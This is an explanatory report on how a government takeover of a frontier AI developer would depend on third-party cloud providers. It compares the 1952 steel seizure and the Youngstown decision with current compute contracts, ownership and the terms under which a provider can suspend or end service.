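# Dependence of AI developers on third-party cloud compute in a government takeover

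## The steel seizure of 1952 and how an AI developer differs from a steel mill

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best current capability. They need large amounts of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Compute includes chips, the networks that connect them, the buildings that house them and the electricity they use. Most frontier developers rent at least part of their compute from cloud providers, companies that own data centers and charge others to use the machines. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

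A government takeover of a developer is any act that gives the government the power to decide how the company trains, runs or releases its models. Some takeovers would be mild, such as an order about a single release. In a seizure, the government takes possession of property or of a company's management. No American government has seized a frontier developer. But in February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilization, against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The legal publication Lawfare objected that Congress had designed the act's powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories, and that they were an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards. A president did seize steel mills in 1952.

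### How Truman took the mills

In the winter of 1951–52, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their union, the United Steelworkers of America, could not agree on a new contract. President Harry Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal panel, and the union put off its strike while the Board worked. In March 1952 the Board recommended terms, which the union accepted and the companies refused. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. By the evening of April 8, the mills were closing and crews were banking the fires, according to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1952) that the Solicitor General later filed with the Supreme Court.

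Truman signed Executive Order 10340 that night. He told the country in a broadcast address that he was directing the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of the mills "and to keep them operating" (Truman Library, 1952).

The list of companies attached to the Truman Library's text of *Executive Order 10340* (1952) has 86 entries. It names 84 different companies, because American Chain and Cable and H. K. Porter each appear twice. Many of the companies are affiliates of one another. For example, four entries begin with "United States Steel" and four with "Bethlehem". Published counts vary, but the differences don't affect the legal history. The Robert H. Jackson Center gives 88 mills, and a photograph caption at the Truman Library (1952) gives 74 companies.

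Truman authorized the Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take whatever plants, facilities and other property of these companies he thought the national defense required, to operate them or have others do so, and to set the terms of employment. Sawyer's order, effective at midnight, covered land, equipment, franchises, rights, funds and any other assets useful in making or selling steel. It excluded coal and metal mines, and railroads whose workers came under a separate labor law.

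Very little changed on the shop floor. Sawyer appointed each company's president "Operating Manager for the United States" by telegram. They were to fly the flag, post a notice, open separate books for the period of government operation, and otherwise make and sell steel as before. Officers and workers kept their jobs. Unless Sawyer directed otherwise, the companies' existing rights and obligations stayed in force, so they could keep paying dividends and bond interest. A president could recommend the release of property he thought was outside the dispute. The union called off the strike, and the mills ran at full production until the end of April.

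The government could seize the steel mills easily because the companies on its list owned them. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Supreme Court called the companies "the mill owners", and Sawyer's telegrams to them covered "all properties of your company". The man who received each telegram already controlled the furnaces, the rolling mills and the workers, so the government could control the output by giving him orders. The mills depended on outside suppliers for some of their ore, fuel and freight, and Sawyer's order did not take over those suppliers. But their contracts remained in force, and they delivered materials for the mills to use up.

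### How the Supreme Court ended it

The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. A federal district judge issued an injunction against the seizure on April 30, an appeals court suspended it the same day, and the Supreme Court heard argument on May 12. On June 2, the Court ruled six to three against the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

Black held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure. Two statutes let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it had dismissed the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act as too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes and had voted the idea down. Black found no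 authority in the Constitution either. He held that command of the armed forces does not include a power to take private property at home to keep labor disputes from stopping production, and that the duty to execute the laws does not make the president a lawmaker. Truman needed authorization from Congress, which had the power to give it.

Justice Robert Jackson wrote a concurrence that lawyers now cite more than Black's opinion. He reasoned that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, because the president then has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where both branches may have a claim and the outcome is likely to depend on events. The president's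 power is lowest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and a court can then uphold him only by finding that the subject is beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in this weakest position because Congress had already provided for the seizure of plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, the condemnation of facilities the government needed, and measures against strikes that endangered the economy at large. Truman had used none of these. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States*, a law review article, traces how Chief Justice John Roberts relied on Jackson's scheme when the Court granted former presidents broad immunity from prosecution in 2024.

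In dissent, Chief Justice Fred Vinson stressed that the nation's entire basic steel production would have shut down without the seizure. A president might similarly broaden a seizure order by naming cloud companies as well as an AI developer, and whether that breadth would help or hurt the president's case is a separate constitutional question.

Truman gave up the mills at once, ending a seizure that had lasted eight weeks, and the strike began the same day. On June 10, he asked Congress for a law that would let him take the mills back (Truman Library, 1952). The Senate refused, 47 to 32, and then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the existing labor law instead.

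### What a frontier developer consists of

For a government's purposes, a steel company in 1952 was a set of plants and the people who worked in them. A frontier AI developer is harder to identify with physical sites. It has researchers and engineers, customer contracts, data, and code for training models and serving them to users. The data includes text, images, records of how people use its products, and human judgments of which answers are better. Its most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

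The comparison with steel is closest, and also most misleading, for the last component, compute. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical worker at a frontier lab who writes as jhallard finds the resemblance to heavy industry real and growing. Developers command land, grid capacity, gas turbines and computing power on a vast scale, and they turn raw input (data) into a product on which other industries build. But the essay also describes developers as bound by compute purchase obligations of $1 billion to nearly $100 billion. Such an obligation gives a developer a claim on machines that another company owns, whereas Bethlehem Steel owned its furnaces.

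According to jhallard, the deeper difference is that an AI developer has no recipe to repeat. A steel mill can keep making the same product, which was all Sawyer asked of it, but an AI developer that does the same thing for six months falls behind its rivals. Keeping up depends on scarce people whose knowledge nobody has written down, and in California, where employers cannot enforce non-compete agreements, those people can leave for a competitor whenever they like. The developer's own product also speeds up its work, because a better coding model helps engineers build the next one faster. These differences affect how much a seized developer would be worth after a year, but whether it could operate on the first day depends more on the computers it runs on.

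### Renting, training and running

A cloud provider typically builds or leases a data center, fills it with accelerators (chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium) and arranges the power. The developer's engineers connect over a network, usually from another city, and use the provider's software to start machines, copy in their code and weights, and shut the machines down. The provider reserves some capacity for single customers, often for years, and shares the rest among many customers as they request it. In both cases, the provider's staff control access to the building, repair the hardware and administer the account system that lets the developer in. If the provider closes the account, the developer has a legal claim but can no longer use the machines.

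An AI developer that rents its compute is like a steel company that owns its formulas and order book and employs excellent metallurgists, but rents furnace time in another firm's mill. Seizing such a company by telegram to its president would have given Sawyer control of the metallurgists and the lease, but not the furnaces.

Developers use the machines for two different jobs. In training, thousands of accelerators or many more work as one machine for weeks or months. The system makes a prediction from a batch of data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Every accelerator has to exchange results with the others at each step, so training needs very fast networks and chips that sit close together, in one data center or a few. Engineers save copies of the weights during training. After an interruption, they can resume from the last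 copy if they have a comparable cluster, but few such clusters exist.

Running a model for users requires less coordination between machines than training it. The developer loads a finished copy of the weights onto a small group of accelerators, sometimes a single server. For each request, the chips use the weights to compute the answer one fragment of text at a time. To serve millions of people, the developer runs many copies, often in several regions and with more than one provider. Losing one copy hardly matters, since other machines pick up the traffic. But the service needs working machines for as long as it operates. If they all stop, a developer that still owns the weights cannot restore the service until somebody supplies new machines.

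### Taking over to run and taking over to stop

Truman seized the steel mills to keep them producing when they were about to shut down. A government might seize an AI developer for a similar reason, for example if the military relied on its models and the company threatened to withdraw them. But it might instead want to halt a training run it considered dangerous or end public access to a model.

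To run a model, a government needs weights, software, competent staff, working accelerators and power, all at once and for as long as it wants the output, but it can stop the model by removing any one of these. The developer's engineers can shut the model down remotely, and the provider can switch off the machines without the developer's consent. A stop order to either company can therefore have some effect, though a lasting stop is more difficult because copies of the weights may exist elsewhere and a developer with a second provider can move its work there. If the government orders only the developer to keep the model running, the developer may not have the means to comply.

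Without seizing anything, the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June 2026 over a suspected way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from the same year, cites public reporting that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had alerted officials to the problem. The essay suggests that if developers come to rely on a few large cloud providers for training and deployment, control over releases may become a three-way relationship between developer, provider and government. The evidence for this is a single episode, some details of which remain classified or disputed. It also involved only a restriction, which is easier to impose than a seizure.

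The main uncertainty for a government that wants to keep the models running is the cloud provider's role. In 1952, one order to each steel mill's owner was enough because the owner had the plant. If a president sent the same order to the head of a frontier AI developer today, it might not give the government control of the compute unless it also named the cloud provider.

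## Who owns the compute that frontier developers use

Unlike the steel companies of 1952, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, nearly all of it in machines owned by cloud providers. It also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that point, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

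Even the provider may not own everything on the site. A property company may own the land and building and lease them to the provider. Electricity comes from a utility or from generators next door, which may have a different owner. The provider usually owns the accelerators, though investors sometimes set up a company solely to buy them and lease them out. The provider owns the cloud software, and the developer runs its own software on top. Banks, funds and guarantors provide the financing. They don't operate any of the site, but they often hold claims on the buildings and accelerators, and they expect to be paid regardless of who controls the developer.

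### Anthropic's contracts

The best evidence about any developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, amended it on November 2 and 10, and listed its shares on November 19.

Anthropic buys little equipment of its own. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June, it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

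The terms below for Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts come from two analyses of its IPO filing, Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

| Provider | Amount | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
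| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the machines. The SpaceX figure is a maximum. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, which would bring the bill to about $3.1 billion a month, but the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, SpaceX, which trains competing models, can end the agreement as easily as Anthropic can.

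Some of the rented capacity appears to be dedicated mainly to one developer. In Indiana, Amazon runs a site called Project Rainier, which it reportedly built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the site had about 700,000 Amazon Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's median figures, it supplied about two-fifths of the compute Anthropic was using. Anthropic is presumably its only or main user, but Amazon owns the machines.

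Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion renting short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

The smaller providers are less certain to deliver. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion and a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts from TeraWulf, on a Kentucky campus that will open in stages in 2027 and 2028. The industry analyst Nick Patience noted in November that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which had missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depended on financing that was not yet in place.

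### What the published totals count

Journalists who read the S-1 in October calculated totals ranging from $475 billion to about $800 billion, mainly because they included different items.

*Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the lowest figure, "at least $475 billion" for cloud services, including $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. The $389.9 billion equals the sum of the four contracts as they stood in October, when Google's minimum was $114.5 billion. That sum combines the minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft with the maximum for SpaceX, so "at least" makes it sound firmer than it is.

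Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reached a total of $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of commitments to various providers and Anthropic's estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for extra capacity on Google's TPU chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, which cannot be right if Global Data Center Hub has read the accounts correctly. At that date, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun. It signed most of its commitments in 2026.

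Kahn's higher figure, "as much as $750 billion", includes chip leases. Kahn gave no breakdown, but $475 billion for cloud services, $125.2 billion in rent on five-year leases and $150 billion for the TPU capacity add up to $750.2 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic left the total for its commitments blank in October. It filled in $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised the figure to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The November 10 figure is the best one for the total, and covers purchases and leases, nearly all of them for compute and related infrastructure. Anthropic's table of obligations excludes the TPU estimate, and adding it would apparently bring the total to more than a trillion dollars.

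Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and about half falls due after 2030. The $70.7 billion is more useful to a government planning a takeover because it much more closely reflects the machines that exist or soon will. A government that seized compute this winter, for example, would not gain a data center that opens in 2028.

### OpenAI's providers

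OpenAI has made no public filing of this kind, so its figures are less certain. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an aggregator's tally of signed contracts at face value, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of that goes to Oracle for Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers, and $250 billion goes to Microsoft under an October 2025 commitment. In the same tally, Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion minimum leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI, which makes Amazon its third-largest supplier. All other providers share the remaining $42 billion or so.

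The ranking by contract value partly reflects computing capacity that providers have promised but not yet delivered. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026. CoreWeave's inclusion suggests that a modest contract for machines already running can matter more than a huge one for machines still to come. OpenAI reports that its total capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

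The larger figures reported for OpenAI are spending projections and don't show what compute it has a right to use. In February 2026, the company told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports a higher forecast for the period to 2030, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a still higher one from a July presentation.

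OpenAI rents compute at the Stargate sites from Oracle, which has itself had to borrow heavily. Oracle announced in November that it had secured all the financing for the infrastructure it owes OpenAI, some of it from Oracle's own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia told its investors that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, had contributed meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

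### Developers that own what they use

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company. An order to one chief executive would therefore reach the researchers, weights, chips and buildings together, much as Sawyer's telegrams did. But because Google is also a hyperscaler, the order would reach its cloud business too. Google told investors that this business used about half of its machine-learning compute in 2025. Some of DeepMind's work falls within that half, because Google sells businesses access to its Gemini models through the cloud division. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used about half of Google's AI compute in 2025, with one-third to two-thirds being plausible.

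If analysts cannot estimate DeepMind's share of the fleet to within a factor of two, officials carrying out a takeover could not easily write an order that seized DeepMind's machines but not the others, some of which run Anthropic's models.

Meta's position is similar, with advertising in place of a cloud business. It held roughly 10 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division, used about half of Meta's working machines. Much of the rest ran the systems that select posts and advertisements for Meta's users. Meta has also begun to rent compute, reportedly signing deals worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google and $20 billion with Oracle. A company that owns its chips may still rent the data centers that house them, and Meta moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance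 sheet, according to *Anthropic's new data centers. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026).

The AI developer xAI is now part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. xAI was the only frontier developer that Epoch AI listed separately as an owner when it began tracking chip ownership in April 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). SpaceXAI probably had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 615,000 H100s. It has since added compute quickly, and SpaceX rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. A government that took over SpaceX to control its models would therefore also become one of Anthropic's larger compute suppliers.

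### Providers as shareholders, customers and rivals

The companies that rent compute to Anthropic also finance it. In March 2026, Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions. In April, Amazon agreed to buy about $5 billion. It offered up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for compute capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Microsoft is also a shareholder.

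These stakes bring little formal control. The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each company can waive its own cap. Anthropic's non-voting stock is held mainly by what it calls "strategic business partners", and the preferred shares that Google and Amazon bought this spring carry no votes. A government that gained control of Google or Amazon could not use those shares to outvote Anthropic's other owners, but it would have far more leverage through the computers that Anthropic uses.

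The providers also use Anthropic's Claude models and sell access to them. Epoch AI estimates that serving Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft also uses and sells access to OpenAI's models, on machines that may equal up to a quarter of the fleet OpenAI uses directly. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales since April 2026. A developer may not be able to move these machines to other work, because the provider operates the service.

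The providers also compete with the developers. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from how it uses their machines. Amazon was Anthropic's cloud provider, shareholder, reseller and competitor when it reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5 in June. The warning may still have been accurate and made in good faith, but officials who rely on a provider for information about a developer, or for help in taking one over, will be dealing with a company that has conflicting financial interests in the outcome.

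### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors. In an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, secure the power, and construct and manage the buildings. Anthropic leases the accelerators and has them installed there. It commits to a building before choosing the chips. The first such site opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

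The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts the data center leases that Anthropic has signed at $530 billion, nearly twice the $276.2 billion in minimum payments the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The comparison is rough because leases and cloud contracts run for different periods and cover different things, but it suggests that Anthropic expects to rely more on leased data centers than on cloud providers for its compute in the 2030s.

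Some layers of a Direct site belong to a new set of owners. In August, Anthropic announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that will develop and operate data centers for Anthropic alone. Funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian financial group, will own it jointly with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. If the US government seized a Theseus data center, it would be taking property partly owned by a foreign state.

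The power contracts last longest, some for 20 years. The equipment leases last five years, so one power contract could span several generations of chips. At some planned sites, Anthropic will pay the fuel costs of gas-fired generators, with no cap.

The chips belong to companies that exist to lease them. One of these companies borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google TPUs for Anthropic's use. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Forkast counts $71 billion of debt in vehicles that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged, apparently including a second deal that was still preliminary. Dina reports that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on data centers it will never own, and that Anthropic already leases TPU capacity under that arrangement.

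The table shows the usual owner or operator in each layer. Individual sites differ.

| Developer | Land and buildings | Power | Accelerators | Cloud software | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rented cloud | Providers or their landlords | Providers arrange it | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, smaller providers | Providers, with Anthropic's scheduling software on top | Providers and their lenders |
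| Anthropic Direct | Theseus and other site partners | Site partners, with fuel at Anthropic's expense in some places | Chip-leasing companies | Probably Anthropic for the most part | Macquarie funds, GIC, private lenders; Broadcom and Google as guarantors |
| OpenAI | Providers or their landlords | Providers arrange it | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon | Providers | Providers; Oracle for its Stargate sites |
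| Google DeepMind | Mostly Google | Google arranges it | Google | Google | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta and outside landlords | Meta or its landlords | Mostly Meta | Mostly Meta | Meta and outside investors |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | SpaceX arranges it | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX and its investors |

So far, Anthropic Direct has mostly changed who Anthropic rents from. Macquarie does not train rival models and has no reason to want the chips Anthropic uses, which is a real gain for Anthropic. But Anthropic still owns neither the building nor the accelerators, and a site where Amazon once provided every layer may now rely on four or five companies.

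The change would make a government takeover easier in some ways and harder in others. A Direct site has one tenant, so an order covering it need not affect anyone else's computing. Anthropic also probably controls more of the software there than in a hyperscaler's data center. Its engineers have spent years building a system that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and a government that had their help would rely less on a provider's account system. But it would need the cooperation of a site operator, a power supplier and a chip lessor, whereas under a cloud contract one large company manages every layer.

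Anthropic expects to put more of its spending into capital investment and leases in future. If it bought the chips and buildings outright, it would come to resemble Bethlehem Steel, but it has barely started, having spent $482 million in half a year.

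## What a government controls if it takes only the developer

If a president sent Sawyer's telegram only to the chief executive of a frontier developer, the company's engineers could keep using its rented compute that evening. How long they could continue would depend on which controls the cloud provider kept and when its contracts let it cut off service.

### Accounts, keys and scheduling software

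Anyone with the administrator credentials for a developer's cloud accounts can run its machines and decide which employees have access. A stolen copy of the encrypted weights is useless without the keys. Scheduling software assigns each job to particular chips, sometimes across several providers. With the help of the people who run these systems, and without contacting the provider, a government could retrain a model, change its safeguards, give it to the military or withdraw it from the public.

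CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, is the clearest public example of how customer and provider divide responsibilities. It covers "bare metal" service, in which the customer gets whole machines and runs its own software on them. OpenAI is solely responsible for what it runs there and for guarding its credentials. CoreWeave may not look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it.

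Amazon Web Services' published terms for ordinary customers (AWS 2026, last updated in June) make the customer responsible for nearly all activity on its account, authorized or not. AWS would therefore have little reason to ask who was instructing the developer's engineers.

The cloud provider keeps control of the power, the network, the hardware and the account system. In a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, some fail every day, so the provider's technicians must make constant repairs to keep a long training run going. If a departing developer employee changed the passwords, the government's managers would have to ask the provider to restore their access. If the employee deleted the encryption keys, even the provider might be unable to recover the data.

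A developer depends even more on its cloud provider when it uses chips the provider designed. Amazon writes the basic software for its Trainium chips, and Google does the same for its TPUs. The developer's engineers may know these chips very well, but they still rely on the provider for updates and for fixes to faults deep in the system.

A government that took over only the developer could decide what the models did for as long as the provider kept the machines running. The provider could not direct the models without the developer's credentials and keys.

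### Taking the company or taking its assets

If the government takes a developer's shares, or puts its managers under orders, the company that signed the cloud contracts is still the customer, so nobody has to transfer them. Under Sawyer's order, the steel companies likewise kept their existing rights and obligations. But if the government takes the weights and code and hands them to a federal agency, the agency has no right to use the rented machines until somebody transfers the contracts to it.

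A government that bought every listed share of Anthropic would still not control the company. Anthropic told investors that a single share, held by its co-founders' company, would carry 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A separate class of stock, created for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, carries the right to elect a majority of the board. To take control, a government would need the Trust's stock or direct authority over the managers.

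Transferring contracts is harder. Under the standard AWS terms, a customer cannot transfer its agreement to someone else without Amazon's consent, and any attempt to do so is void. The customer also may not transfer its login credentials to another organization, though it can share private keys with agents and contractors who work for it. A government could probably stay within these terms if it left the developer's staff in their jobs, but moving the credentials to a national laboratory would break the terms.

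OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave gives it more freedom to transfer the agreement. Either company can transfer the whole contract without the other's consent as part of a merger or a sale of substantially all its assets. Most other transfers need consent, including those that happen "by operation of law", but neither side may withhold it unreasonably. A compulsory taking may not count as a sale, so the government would probably need CoreWeave's consent, and if CoreWeave refused, a court might have to decide whether the refusal was reasonable.

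The same clause lets either company assign the contract to an affiliate without consent, and the definition of an affiliate includes any entity that controls more than half of the votes in the company. If a federal corporation acquired most of the votes in the OpenAI company that signed the contract, it could apparently take over the contract without asking CoreWeave.

Some contracts also have a change-of-control clause, which protects one party if the other gets a new owner. In the published text of the contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI, CoreWeave needs OpenAI's consent to a change of control, but OpenAI does not need CoreWeave's. CoreWeave blacked out a passage next to this clause before filing the contract, so the full terms may differ.

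A transfer would not let the government use the machines for anything it liked. OpenAI may use them only for its own business and that of its affiliates, which includes serving customers. An agency could buy OpenAI's services, but if it cleared the cluster to run weapons simulations, CoreWeave could argue that this broke the contract.

### When a provider can suspend or end service

The two published contracts differ most in how easily the provider can stop.

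| | AWS standard terms | CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Immediately on notice, for reasons that include security risks, possible legal liability, material breach and late payment | Only for binding legal demands, agreed outages, events beyond CoreWeave's control, or unpaid bills that OpenAI does not dispute |
| Ending the contract without fault | AWS can leave on 30 days' notice | No such right in the published text |
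| Ending the contract for fault | Material breach that lasts 30 days, or sooner in some cases | Material breach that OpenAI does not fix in time, or insolvency proceedings |
| Unlawful use by the customer | Can justify suspension, and termination if the problem continues | CoreWeave can claim compensation but cannot terminate |
| After the contract ends | Usually 30 days to retrieve data, but not if AWS ended the contract for cause or at a government's request | In most cases CoreWeave keeps the service running for a transition period, and OpenAI pays for it |

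A developer that commits to spending billions of dollars over several years will not rely on the standard terms alone. Amazon has presumably given Anthropic firmer promises, closer to those in the second column. The standard terms show which rights a provider keeps when the customer has no bargaining power.

A takeover might give a cloud provider grounds to stop serving the developer. AWS can suspend a customer on its standard terms that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course", and its lawyers could argue that a company under government management has done so. CoreWeave can terminate its contract with OpenAI if OpenAI becomes the subject of a receivership, so a government would risk termination if it took control through a court-appointed receiver, but not through an ordinary board majority.

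CoreWeave's contract also excuses failures that result from "government actions or restrictions". That excuse looks weak if the government takes over only the developer, because CoreWeave would have to show that it could not reasonably get around the obstacle, and a new manager at OpenAI would not prevent CoreWeave from running its servers.

Late payment is a more likely problem. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If they left after a takeover, the government might have to pay the providers itself within weeks. OpenAI must tell its provider CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at any point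 in the next four months, so CoreWeave would have some warning.

Once the fixed periods in its agreements with Anthropic end, SpaceX could leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so it would not have to object to the takeover. The notice clause was in the first published terms, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) calculates that if SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, it could be out of one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May 2027.

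### Amazon's suspension of Parler

In January 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS) showed how quickly a cloud provider can cut off a customer. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, had used AWS since 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. On January 9, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. It said that Parler had no effective way of dealing with posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline on the night of January 10.

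Parler sued the next morning, arguing among other things that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. In the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the next clause of the contract let AWS suspend or terminate immediately if Parler was in breach, and that Parler had not denied that some posts broke the rules. Parler feared "extinction", but it admitted that damages could compensate for much of the harm, which weakened its case for emergency relief.

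Judge Rothstein ruled on January 21, ten days after Parler sued, but did not decide whether AWS had broken the contract. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler Judge denies restoration on Amazon* reported that she did not dismiss Parler's underlying claims and that Amazon had called the suspension a "last resort".

AWS has since changed its standard terms. It can still suspend a customer immediately for a material breach, but it can now terminate for that breach only if the customer cannot fix it or has not fixed it within 30 days. The change would have done little for Parler, because suspension also takes a customer offline.

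A frontier developer would be in a stronger position than Parler because it would have a negotiated contract and a government's backing, and it might not have breached that contract. But a court could still take ten days to rule in the developer's favor, and a military service that relied on the developer's model would need other machines to run it in the meantime.

### An example with three providers

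A developer might have 100 units of compute, with 60 at provider A, 30 at B and 10 at C, and use 25 units to serve its models to users and 75 for training and research. Anthropic's split is probably similar. Kahn puts the cost of serving its customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 27 percent of the $8.9 billion that Global Data Center Hub gives for all its compute and infrastructure. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing is larger than that total, so it probably includes other research costs.

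Of the 25 serving units, 12 are at provider A, 8 at B and 5 at C. One large training run uses 40 units at A, and smaller experiments use the rest. A and B have long contracts like CoreWeave's, while C has terms like AWS's standard ones. The government controls the developer's management, keeps its engineers and pays its bills.

A willing cloud provider helps with problems and sells extra capacity when it can. A neutral one does what the contract requires. A hostile one stops service as soon as it can and may breach the contract. The table shows how many units are still running.

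| Providers | Day 1 | Day 30 | When the contracts end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All willing | 100 | 100, plus any spare capacity they can sell | 100 or more |
| All neutral | 100 | 100 | Whatever the government can buy at the market price |
| All hostile, but within their contracts | 90 to 100 | 90 | 0 |
| A breaks its contract; B and C neutral | 40 | 40, unless a court orders A to resume | Whatever B and C will sell |
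| All break their contracts | 0 | 0, unless a court orders them to resume | 0 |

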